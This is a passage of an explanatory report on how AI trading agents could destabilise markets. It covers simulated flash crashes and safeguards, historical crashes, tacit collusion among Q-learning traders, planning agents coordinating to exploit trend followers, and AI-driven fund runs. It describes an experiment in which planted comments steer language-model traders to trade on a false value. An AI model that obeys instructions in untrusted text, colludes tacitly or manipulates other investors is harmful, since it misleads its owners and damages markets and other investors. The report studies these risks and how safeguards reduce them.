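Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the share's true value within the hour. They ran each setting 50 times with different random numbers. The table shows the results for agents that decide like DeepSeek, next to the fall the formula predicts for steady selling.

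| Agents | Shares they hold | Fall from the formula | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | $1.46 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | $2.19 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | $2.92 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | $4.38 | 100% |
| 400 | 120,000 | $5.83 | 100% |

The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. A tester who stopped at 100 agents would have concluded that the headline was almost harmless, but with 200 agents a crash was very likely.

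In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 for four minutes after the headline while the agents were still deciding what to do. It then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. This left the agents' own customers 5.2% worse off on average than if they had held their shares. With 800 agents, customers ended 10.5% worse off.

The old hoaxes had similar effects. The Emulex release caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents of any of the three models. The 2013 tweet caused a crash in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect in a market of Luna agents.

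To save time, the simulated agents draw their decisions from the measured probabilities instead of calling a model. The researchers checked this shortcut by having Luna make the decisions live for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, exactly as it had with the shortcut. But Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone, so this check is only weak evidence that the shortcut is accurate for agents that sell because the price is falling.

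### Making an existing crash worse

DeepSeek agents can also turn an ordinary sale into a crash without any false news. The sale of 120,000 shares lowers the price by 2.6% on its own, but with 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, it led to a flash crash in 94% of runs. The first fall leaves agents with losses, so some sell, and the price falls further.

Without agents, the larger sale caused a 9.2% fall. DeepSeek agents also deepened this fall, to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Gemini agents made it only slightly worse, reaching 11.6% with 800, partly because some of them bought as the price fell. Luna agents had no effect.

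Since these results depend on nine answers per situation, the researchers redrew the answers at random 30 times to see how much the results changed. The 17.3% fall with 400 DeepSeek agents is fairly solid, since it mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so that result could come down to a few unusual answers.

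Faster agents made the larger crash much worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell 35.9% instead of 17.3%, because the agents could sell sooner and the value traders had less time to absorb each round of sales. Reducing a model's latency therefore doesn't remove the need for a safeguard that works without the model.

### What each safeguard did

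Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that a broker or an agent's operator could add, as well as the trading pause that US exchanges use for shares in large companies.

The first is a freeze, in which ordinary code blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations of a normal minute's price change. The second is a set of hard limits, which cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The exchange pause keeps the price within 5% of its average over the past five minutes, and halts trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds.

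The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
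| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The order freeze was the best single safeguard because the first few sales triggered it, which kept most of the other orders from reaching the market. Hard limits worked well against the two sales but less well against the headline, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed.

Requiring a second source did nothing when the agents reacted to prices instead of news. It can also fail if a second outlet copies the first. When the check missed the false headline for half of 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. Adding the order freeze and hard limits prevented all of these crashes.

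The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. In the larger sale, trading paused about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. The simulation has only this automatic pause, but a real exchange can also stop trading because of suspicious news, as Nasdaq did with Emulex, though only after the price had more than halved.

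### Why halting works and selling doesn't

An alternative to stopping an agent after a 3% loss is to sell its shares automatically. The $10 million fund in the first example used the same kind of rule. In the simulated market, this rule caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

The agents' stop-losses are all close together, so the first forced sales push the price past the next agents' limits, forcing them to sell and pushing it down further. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price would immediately fall by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48 under the price rule, even before liquidity thinned. The other 50 runs were probably the ones where Luna agents faced the smaller sale, because that sale lowers the price by only 2.6% and Luna does not sell on price changes alone.

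The size of this collapse is unrealistic because a linear price rule exaggerates the effect of very large orders, and real investors buy at different prices and choose different stop-losses. But the direction of the price move is convincing, because it requires only a large group of investors with similar limits and too few buyers.

A halted agent keeps its shares, so it doesn't add to the selling. In this market the price always recovers because the share is still worth $100, and the agent's owner benefits from the recovery.

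Wang and Saxena also ran a test with true bad news, in which the share's value fell by 8% and stayed there. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value, and their customers ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held on to their shares. With the order freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Wang and Saxena conclude that a halt doesn't trap investors in a falling share. This conclusion is too strong because the share in their test loses its value all at once. In a decline that lasts for months, a halted agent would keep losing money until someone restarted it.

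The order freeze can also trigger when there is no shock. With these settings, a fall of roughly 16 cents in a minute triggers it, and a single agent's sale moves the price by 12 cents. In an hour without any shock, the freeze triggered an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Real markets have more sudden price moves than this simulated one, so the same rule would probably cause more false alarms there. In the simulation, a threshold of five standard deviations reduced false alarms to 0.2 per hour with DeepSeek and 1.5 with Gemini, and the freeze still worked almost as well when combined with hard limits.

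### Which assumptions matter

The researchers changed the market and the agents in 14 ways, one at a time. The table shows some of these tests for agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions. Most used 30 runs instead of 50, so the baseline differs slightly from the earlier figure.

| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Fall in the larger sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
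| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Mixing the three models made little difference to the crashes after the false headline, because all three sell in response to it. Giving the agents different instructions, such as acting as a long-term saver or a day trader, made these crashes rare with 200 agents but not with 400. The different instructions also made the smaller sale cause a crash in every run with a population of Luna agents, because those told to follow trends sold when prices fell.

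Varying the decision cycles was the only change that made headline crashes with 400 agents rare. In this version each agent has its own cycle, between 60 and 600 seconds long. A rough calculation, again not from the paper, shows why. Suppose an agent with a cycle of T seconds starts its next decision at a random time within T seconds of the headline and places its order T seconds later. Its order then arrives between T and 2T seconds after the headline. At time t, only agents with cycles between t/2 and t can be selling, and the selling rate is at most

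373 × 300 × ln 2 / 540 ≈ 144 shares per second.

This is less than a third of the 467 shares per second sold on a common cycle, and slightly less than the rate for 150 agents on a common cycle. With 600 agents on varied cycles, the rate rises to about 216 shares per second, close to that of 200 agents on a common cycle, and 97% of runs crash. So varied cycles raise the number of agents needed for a crash but do not remove the danger.

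Real agents run on different models, hardware and instructions, so their timing should vary widely. But some features could synchronize them. 卜 reports in *睡着觉也能炒股？* that Robinhood plans to let customers give agents repeating instructions, such as to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. If thousands of customers choose the same time, their agents will all act then.

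### How far the results apply to real markets

The base market is very thin. If the square-root law applied to the smaller sale, a 2.5% fall in a share with 2% daily volatility would mean that only about 77,000 shares, worth less than $8 million, normally trade per day. Large companies' shares trade far more. The comparison is rough because researchers usually observe the law only for orders that are much smaller relative to daily volume.

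Wang and Saxena therefore repeated the headline test in markets 2, 5 and 10 times deeper, with more value traders and a smaller price impact. The number of agents needed to crash the price grew in proportion to the depth. In the market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. That is about 1% of the 150,000 agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September.

The comparison probably overstates how close a crash is. All 1,500 accounts would each have to hold about $30,000 of the same share. Many accounts may hold the most popular shares, but the markets for those shares are likely to be much more than five times deeper. And 1% of all accounts are unlikely to own the same thinly traded share.

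Customers' agents would also have to react in the same way. The models listed for Robinhood customers include GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Luna is listed as free until the end of 2026, so many customers may use it. But it is a newer model than the Luna in the experiment and may react differently to a headline. Robinhood's default approval step would also spread out the orders, because customers would respond on their phones at different times.

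The price rule may also exaggerate the crash. Its most important result is that selling the same 120,000 shares lowers the price far more in four minutes than in ten. But as Bouchaud and colleagues noted, the speed of an order makes almost no difference to its price impact in real data. In the market five times deeper, selling the 120,000 shares lowers the price by about 0.5%. A square-root law that matches this fall predicts that selling the 1,500 agents' 450,000 shares would lower the price by only about 1%, but in the simulation it falls by 5% or more. The real effect of a sudden panic is probably somewhere in between, because the law describes ordinary trading and is a poor guide to a market that buyers are leaving.

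The value traders could bias the results in the opposite direction. They always value the share correctly at $100, ignore the false headline, and never run out of money. Real buyers of Emulex could not be sure what the company was worth, and the price fell by 59%, far more than in the simulation with 400 agents. If some of the simulated value traders had waited for confirmation, fewer agents would have been enough to cause a crash.

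The agents' simplicity could bias the results in either direction. They can't search for other news, and they have no other shares to buy with the money from a sale. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the language-model traders that kept prices close to true value could see the gap between the two. The paper concludes that correlated behaviour need not destabilise a market. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, the agents saw only recent prices, their own position and sometimes a headline. Whether similar agents calm a market or crash it therefore depends heavily on the information they all see.

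No direct evidence from real markets shows how strongly agents react together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no study that records coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

The comparison of safeguards is more reliable than the estimate of how many agents it takes to cause a crash. Together, the order freeze and hard limits kept each shock within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents in every variation the researchers tried, but all of those variations used the same price rule. Wang and Saxena suggest fitting ABIDES, the order-book simulator, to the order book of one real share to estimate how many agents the share could withstand.

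## How similar automated decisions deepen a market fall

In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a false headline made agents sell together, and closely spaced stop-losses triggered one another as the price fell. This chain of stop-loss sales is called feedback selling. Each sale may be sensible for the investor who makes it. Programs with the same risk rules are prone to feedback selling because they sell in the same conditions. Programs that share data or models also tend to form similar views.

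### A rule that feeds on its own sales

Portfolio insurance is a strategy that sells shares as the market falls and buys them back as it rises, to limit an investor's losses. In one simple version, the investor sets a floor and keeps a fixed multiple of the cushion above that floor in shares:

shares held = 3 × (total wealth − floor).

Suppose an investor has $100 million and a floor of $75 million. The rule puts three times the $25 million difference, or $75 million, in shares and leaves $25 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the holding drops to $67.5 million and total wealth to $92.5 million. The rule now allows only 3 × 17.5 = $52.5 million in shares, so the investor sells $15 million, a fifth of the original holding.

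Now suppose many investors do this. Let κ be the further fall, in percent, that their sales cause after the market drops 1%. The rounds of selling add up in the same way as the rounds of credit tightening among lenders, so if κ is below 1, a first fall of x grows to

x / (1 − κ).

A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, and a κ of 0.8 makes it five times as large. At κ = 1, the selling continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt. κ rises with the share of the market that follows the rule and with the price impact of each sale.

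### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of US shares in October 1987, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up after that month's crash. A typical model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, much like the rule above. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) cites a Wall Street Journal article from a week before the crash in which critics warned that such selling could snowball.

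The fall began on Wednesday, October 14, after news of a large trade deficit and a tax bill that would have made company takeovers less attractive. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then (20% of $60 billion), but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

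On Monday, October 19, the insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. That was over 40% of futures sales, excluding those by market makers. Futures became cheaper than the shares behind them, so arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m., insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow Jones index fell almost 9%. It ended the day down 22.6%. The insurers had still made only a small fraction of the sales indicated by their models.

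Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused. According to Carlson, the Securities and Exchange Commission thought it had made the selling faster and more concentrated. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the futures market that portfolio insurers used and so had an interest in the answer, called it one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said the trading data did not fit a cascade.

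In defense of portfolio insurance, Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with the strategy, calculated that insurers sold only 0.2% of the total value of US shares on October 19. How much such sales lower the market depends on liquidity. With $60 billion insured, a 1% fall triggers about $1.2 billion of sales. If each billion lowers the market by 0.05%, then κ = 0.06 and a 10% fall becomes 10.6%. If each billion lowers it by 0.5%, then κ = 0.6 and a 10% fall becomes 25%. Both impact figures are made up to illustrate how people could agree on the size of the sales but disagree about how much they deepened the crash.

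Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, support the second view. They measured the price impact of about 400,000 orders in individual US shares and scaled it up to the whole market. Their formula predicts that the insurers' sales during the crash would lower prices by 16.8%, while prices actually fell 32%. The traditional assumption that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1% predicts a fall of only 0.6%. Their formula is rough, though. It predicts a fall of 46% for the 1929 crash, when prices actually fell 25%.

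Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, suggest why liquidity could be so poor. Investors learn from prices, so a fall can look like a sign that someone has bad news, even when the sellers are only following a formula. Potential buyers then hold back. According to Jacobs (1997), in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, insured assets worth 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall in this model if nobody foresees the sales. Jacobs is an investment manager and a critic of portfolio insurance, but Leland, who co-wrote the model, helped create the strategy.

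### Quantitative funds in August 2007 and the Flash Crash of 2010

In August 2007, many quantitative share funds lost heavily in a week when the US market barely changed. These funds used statistics to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, and they had often picked the same shares. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind. It lost 1.2% on Tuesday, August 7, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. Real funds often used borrowed money, which multiplied their losses.

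Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. It sold the shares that looked cheap and bought back the ones that looked expensive, so every fund with similar positions lost money. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits and closed their positions too. Friday's rebound fits this explanation, since bad news about the companies would probably have lowered prices for longer. But the first seller's identity is still unknown, and Kyle and Obizhaeva left this episode out of their study because there are no available data on the size of the sales.

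In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, index futures fell about 5% and recovered within minutes. According to US regulators, a fund company had begun selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It treated heavy trading as a sign of liquidity, but few traders wanted to keep what they bought.

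The exchange that ran the futures market disputed this account because the order was small compared with a day's trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate the order at 1.5% of average daily volume, and their formula predicts a fall of only 0.6%. They suggest that the speed of the selling may have increased its effect. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

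### Why thousands of clients can behave like two

The funds of 2007 looked like many separate investors but behaved more like a few. To measure this, suppose N investors each have an opinion about the market. Each opinion varies from day to day with variance σ², and the correlation between any two opinions is ρ. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average opinion:

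σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

For n completely independent investors, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This n is the effective number of independent decision-makers. With ρ = 0.1, ten investors count as 5.3 and a thousand count as 9.9. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so adding investors eventually makes almost no difference. The same can happen inside one firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods, and warns that correlated errors could make these seemingly varied portfolios a single hidden bet if all the agents run on one language model.

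Kohli applies the formula to investors who take advice from AI agents. Part of each client's view is personal, and this part makes up a share h of the variance. The rest comes from the language model. Of that, a share c is common to all models, and the remainder is shared only by clients of the same provider. The chance that two random clients have the same provider is H, the sum of the squared market shares. So

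ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H].

Kohli uses h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which give

ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

The effective number is therefore 1/0.49, or about two, no matter how many clients there are. If every client had a different provider, H would be zero, but the number would rise only to about 3.5.

These inputs vary in quality. H comes from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider accounted for 80.5% of use, but most of those users were not asking for investment advice. The personal share of 0.4 is an assumption, and if it were 0.8, the effective number would be about six.

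The value of c comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 situations with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across models. About half of the remaining variance was common to the models. More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so buying models from several companies may add less variety than expected.

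This estimate of c may be too high for individual trades. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each situation, which removes some of the randomness that would make real agents differ. The common part also includes sensible reactions to a trend or an analyst's opinion that every model saw. The link with capability is based on only seven models.

### Similar opinions and similar sales

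Kohli's main result is that similar opinions do not cause most of the market-wide selling. In the simulation, each client's agent chooses among 20 US stocks and checks the portfolio's risk every day. Half the agents follow a volatility target. They cut holdings when prices swing more than a set amount, and halve them if volatility reaches twice the target. Thirty percent follow a drawdown rule and halve holdings after a 15% loss.

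Kohli measures "tail liquidation", the five-day market fall caused by the agents alone that only 1% of periods exceed. It was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5%, and 2.2% at 15%. Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. The always-on agents caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail liquidation as these advisers. Each ratio comes from three runs and is imprecise. When agents managed 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

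Making the agents depend on fewer providers did not increase tail liquidation. An agent that dislikes one company usually sells its shares and buys another's, so opinions can cause crowding in individual shares, as in August 2007, but little selling of the market as a whole. Risk rules, by contrast, turn shares into cash across the whole portfolio, as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

The table shows what happened when Kohli changed all agents' opinions or automation, starting with agents that manage 5% of the market.

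| Change | Tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable change |
| Large random differences added to agents' opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk-rule settings for each client | −52% |
| Cap on agents' trading on days of heavy agent trading | −35% |
| Spread trades, different settings and cap together | −63% |

The combined effect of the last three changes would be about 76% if they worked independently, but it is smaller because they prevent some of the same sales. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Different settings worked best for volatility targets, and slower trading worked best for drawdown rules. Wang and Saxena's results are consistent with this, since varied timing reduced their headline crashes and mixing models barely did.

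Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three changes. They made the final low of 2008 slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought back before the market reached bottom. Risk rules therefore seem most dangerous in sudden crashes, when volatility has no time to settle before the low.

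All of this comes from one researcher's calibrated model, whose agents follow written rules instead of running language models. There is little real trading data to check it against, as with Wang and Saxena's results. The model represents other investors only by a formula for price impact, so nobody looks for bargains or sells ahead of the agents, as traders did in 1987.

Ordinary market data might not reveal the danger in advance. In Kohli's simulation, agents with 15% of the market raised yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports a simulation in which several firms trained trading agents on similar data. The agents' positions were about equally correlated in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of joint drawdowns rose from 39.2% to 79.3% under stress. Kohli proposes that supervisors instead track an index that combines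 the agents' total buying and selling with volatility and price impact. Across simulated markets, this index explained 56% of the variation in later tail liquidation, while provider concentration explained none.

### When the shared information is wrong

Provider concentration matters much more when only one provider's model fails. Kohli simulated five days of wrongly pessimistic opinions from a single provider. The market fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the error reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference, but the three changes to automation roughly halved the fall.

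Ross and colleagues tested a stronger version of this in their market of language-model traders. In every round, all the agents read eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that believes the comments values a share with a fair value of $120 at only $92 to $96. If the price is $100, it sells when it should buy.

When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions in untrustworthy text, which is a real weakness in an agent that reads news.

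### Evidence that AI traders imitate less than people

People also sell together, often because they see others selling. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models do the same. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the views in the paper are their own. They used language models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. Herding here means ignoring one's own signal to follow the crowd.

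The models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their signals and traded on others' actions in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models traded on others' actions, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

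The models were partly just bad at learning from other traders. In almost two thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone. In one case, the price had dropped to 15.52 after four sales in a row, but an agent with a bad signal still bought because it calculated a value of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and ignored what the sales implied. When the researchers told them when following the crowd would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version.

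The experiment used older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, and drew each signal separately. Real customers' agents often read the same news, so they can make the same trade without imitating anyone. Lee (2026) treats herding and reliance on the same models as separate sources of correlation. In one round of the experiment, every Claude 3.5 agent calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, which was also its price, and declined to trade on that signal. AI traders may therefore copy each other less than people do and still act more alike. Similarly, the insurers of 1987 didn't need to imitate each other to sell at the same time, because they were all following formulas that called for selling.

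### What would make automation stabilising

Automation can steady a market if enough programs buy when the price falls too far. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with accurate information, and prices stayed closest to fair value when the agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most strongly on the gap between price and fair value. But those agents received an estimate of fair value, which no real investor gets. Programs that buy in a crash also need spare cash and must still be within their loss limits.

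Selling rules do less harm when they have different settings and act more slowly. But a firm may not want to make these changes alone, because a fund that spreads its sales over five days while its competitors sell at once may get the worst prices. Kohli's changes had no measurable cost to clients, but they applied to every agent, so a single firm that adopted them might still face a cost.

Announcing mechanical sales in advance could also help, because buyers would know that the sales did not reflect bad news. Jacobs discusses this remedy for portfolio insurance. The drawback is that other traders can sell first, as some did in October 1987.

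Fast automated selling also leaves central banks less time to respond. In 1987 the Federal Reserve promised support on the morning after the crash, and its officials phoned large banks to keep them lending. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a theoretical model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, even if ordinary days become calmer. In their model, the chance of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities respond. They therefore favour central bank support with terms fixed in advance, so that automated traders can account for it before selling. Such a guarantee could also encourage firms to take larger risks in good times.

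## Learning systems that respond to one another: collusion, manipulation and runs

The simulated agents that sold after a false headline would have sold even if each had been alone in the market. But some trading programs gradually adapt to one another, because they learn from their profits and those profits depend on their rivals' orders. Such programs can settle into behaviour that nobody designed, such as holding back orders to keep profits high or withdrawing from a sound fund.

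### How a Q-learning trader learns

Much of the research uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward that the action will bring. After each action it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + ρ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest result, and ρ sets the weight given to future rewards. With α = 0.1, an entry of 10 rises to 11 after a result worth 20. The program usually picks the action with the highest Q, but sometimes explores by picking at random. Designers typically reduce exploration over time.

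Nothing in the formula refers to other traders. Their effect on the program comes only through its rewards and the situations it sees.

### Collusion without communication

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with several such traders that have private information about what an asset is worth. The price responds to all orders combined, including random orders from other investors, so a trader that buys too aggressively reveals its information and raises the price it pays.

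A made-up example shows why such traders gain by trading less. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy x₁ and x₂ thousand shares, the first earns x₁ × (10 − x₁ − x₂) thousand dollars.

| Behaviour | Shares bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $12,500 each |
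| One holds back, the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

Each trader is tempted to cheat. But suppose both respond to cheating by competing in every later round. Cheating then gains $1,563 once and costs $1,389 per round afterwards, so holding back pays if

1,389 × ρ / (1 − ρ) ≥ 1,563,

which means ρ must be at least 0.53.

Dou and colleagues found that their traders could learn this kind of strategy without agreement, communication or intent. The traders can't see each other's orders, so they have to detect cheating from the price. In the example, the price rises to $105 when both hold back and to $106.25 when one cheats. A trader can easily notice that difference if random orders usually move the price by 10 cents, but not if they move it by $3. This price-trigger mechanism therefore appears only when there is little random trading and prices are not already very efficient,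 according to a 2024 version of the paper.

The other mechanism is a shared learning bias, and it works even in noisy or efficient markets. A large order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. Its Q value drops and the trader stops placing such orders, so the Q value is rarely corrected, even though these orders are profitable on average. Small orders lose less in the same circumstances, so traders keep placing them and the Q values recover. If all the traders learn this way, they all become too cautious and earn more than they would by competing, even though none of them is punishing the others.

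A tester can look for the difference by forcing one trader to place an unusually large order. If the others trade more aggressively for a while afterwards, they have probably learned to punish. If they barely react, a shared bias is more likely, and training the traders with different algorithms or settings may remove it.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers deny any agreement or intent. This is a reasonable point about the word, and perhaps about who deserves blame, but it doesn't change the effect on the market. In the example, competing traders raise the price to $106.67, while traders who hold back leave it at $105, further from the true value of $110. Dou, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient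 as well as stable.

### Planning agents that exploit trend followers

A basic Q-learning trader has to try an action to find out what it earns. A planning agent uses a model of the market to compare sequences of actions before taking the first one, so it is better suited to strategies that lose money at first.

One such strategy is to start a trend for others to follow. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

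Suppose a share is worth $100, and each 1,000 shares bought or sold move the price by $1. Trend followers buy 2,000 shares for every dollar the price has just risen. Two planning agents buy 1,000 shares each at an average of $101, which takes the price to $102. The trend followers then buy 4,000 shares and push the price to $106. The planners sell at an average of $105 and make $4,000 each. Without the trend followers, they would have sold at an average of $101 and made nothing.

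Coordination matters because an agent that tries this alone makes only $2,000. The trend followers paid an average of $104 for shares worth $100, so they lose up to $16,000 when the price returns to normal.

The same plan works in reverse against investors who must sell after a fall, such as the portfolio insurers of 1987. A stress test of a stop-loss or volatility rule should therefore include a trader that knows the rule and tries to trigger it. Replaying past prices won't reveal the weakness if nobody was exploiting the rule at the time.

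### When AI investors decide whether to leave a fund

Learning can also lead investors to run from a sound fund. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces the investors in a standard model of a mutual fund with AI. Its views are the researchers' own.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share for 1.00 now or stay until the fund's investments pay off. To pay out 1.00, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it can't sell quickly at full price. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

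2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are.

When θ = 0.6, staying brings 1.20 if nobody else redeems. If 20 others redeem, it brings 1.2 × 25/30 = 1.00, the same as redeeming, and if 29 others redeem, it brings 0.79. The best choice therefore depends on how many others redeem. Redeeming is better below θ = 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.77, regardless of what others do.

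Anand and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning investors for 500,000 rounds, with α = 0.1. Each round was independent, so the update rule had no term for future rewards. The investors coordinated almost perfectly, redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above. An investor who expects each of the others to redeem with probability one half should switch at the same threshold. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.56, all the investors would have done better if they had all stayed.

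The researchers then added default risk. With probability θ the fund's investments paid the full return, and otherwise investors who stayed got nothing. The average payoff did not change, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning investors now kept redeeming until θ reached roughly 0.85, well inside the range where staying is always better on average.

The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that gets burned once and then avoids even cold stoves. In a rough calculation with θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.60 on average if nobody redeems. A default brings a reward of zero, which multiplies the investor's estimate of the value of staying by 0.9. Five defaults in a row reduce that estimate from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain 1.00 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so it is almost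 sure to happen at some point in tens of thousands of rounds.

From then on, the investor redeems except when it explores, which it does less and less, so it rarely sees what staying pays. Its departure also lowers the payoff for the others. Once 29 have left, staying pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default takes the last investor's estimate of that payoff below 1.00.

Several variations fit this explanation. When the researchers raised the payout after a default from zero to 0.75 and lowered the payout in good times to keep the average the same, the switching point fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 0.77. When all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, the switching point rose to about 0.95, even though redeeming had become risky too.

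This is much the same weakness as the shared learning bias in the trading experiment, but here too much caution costs the investors money, whereas it raised the traders' profits. It also hurts the 20 who can't redeem. At θ = 0.8, each of those 20 would expect 1.60 if everyone stayed, but only 1.00 once the 30 active investors had left.

### Language models that disagree about each other

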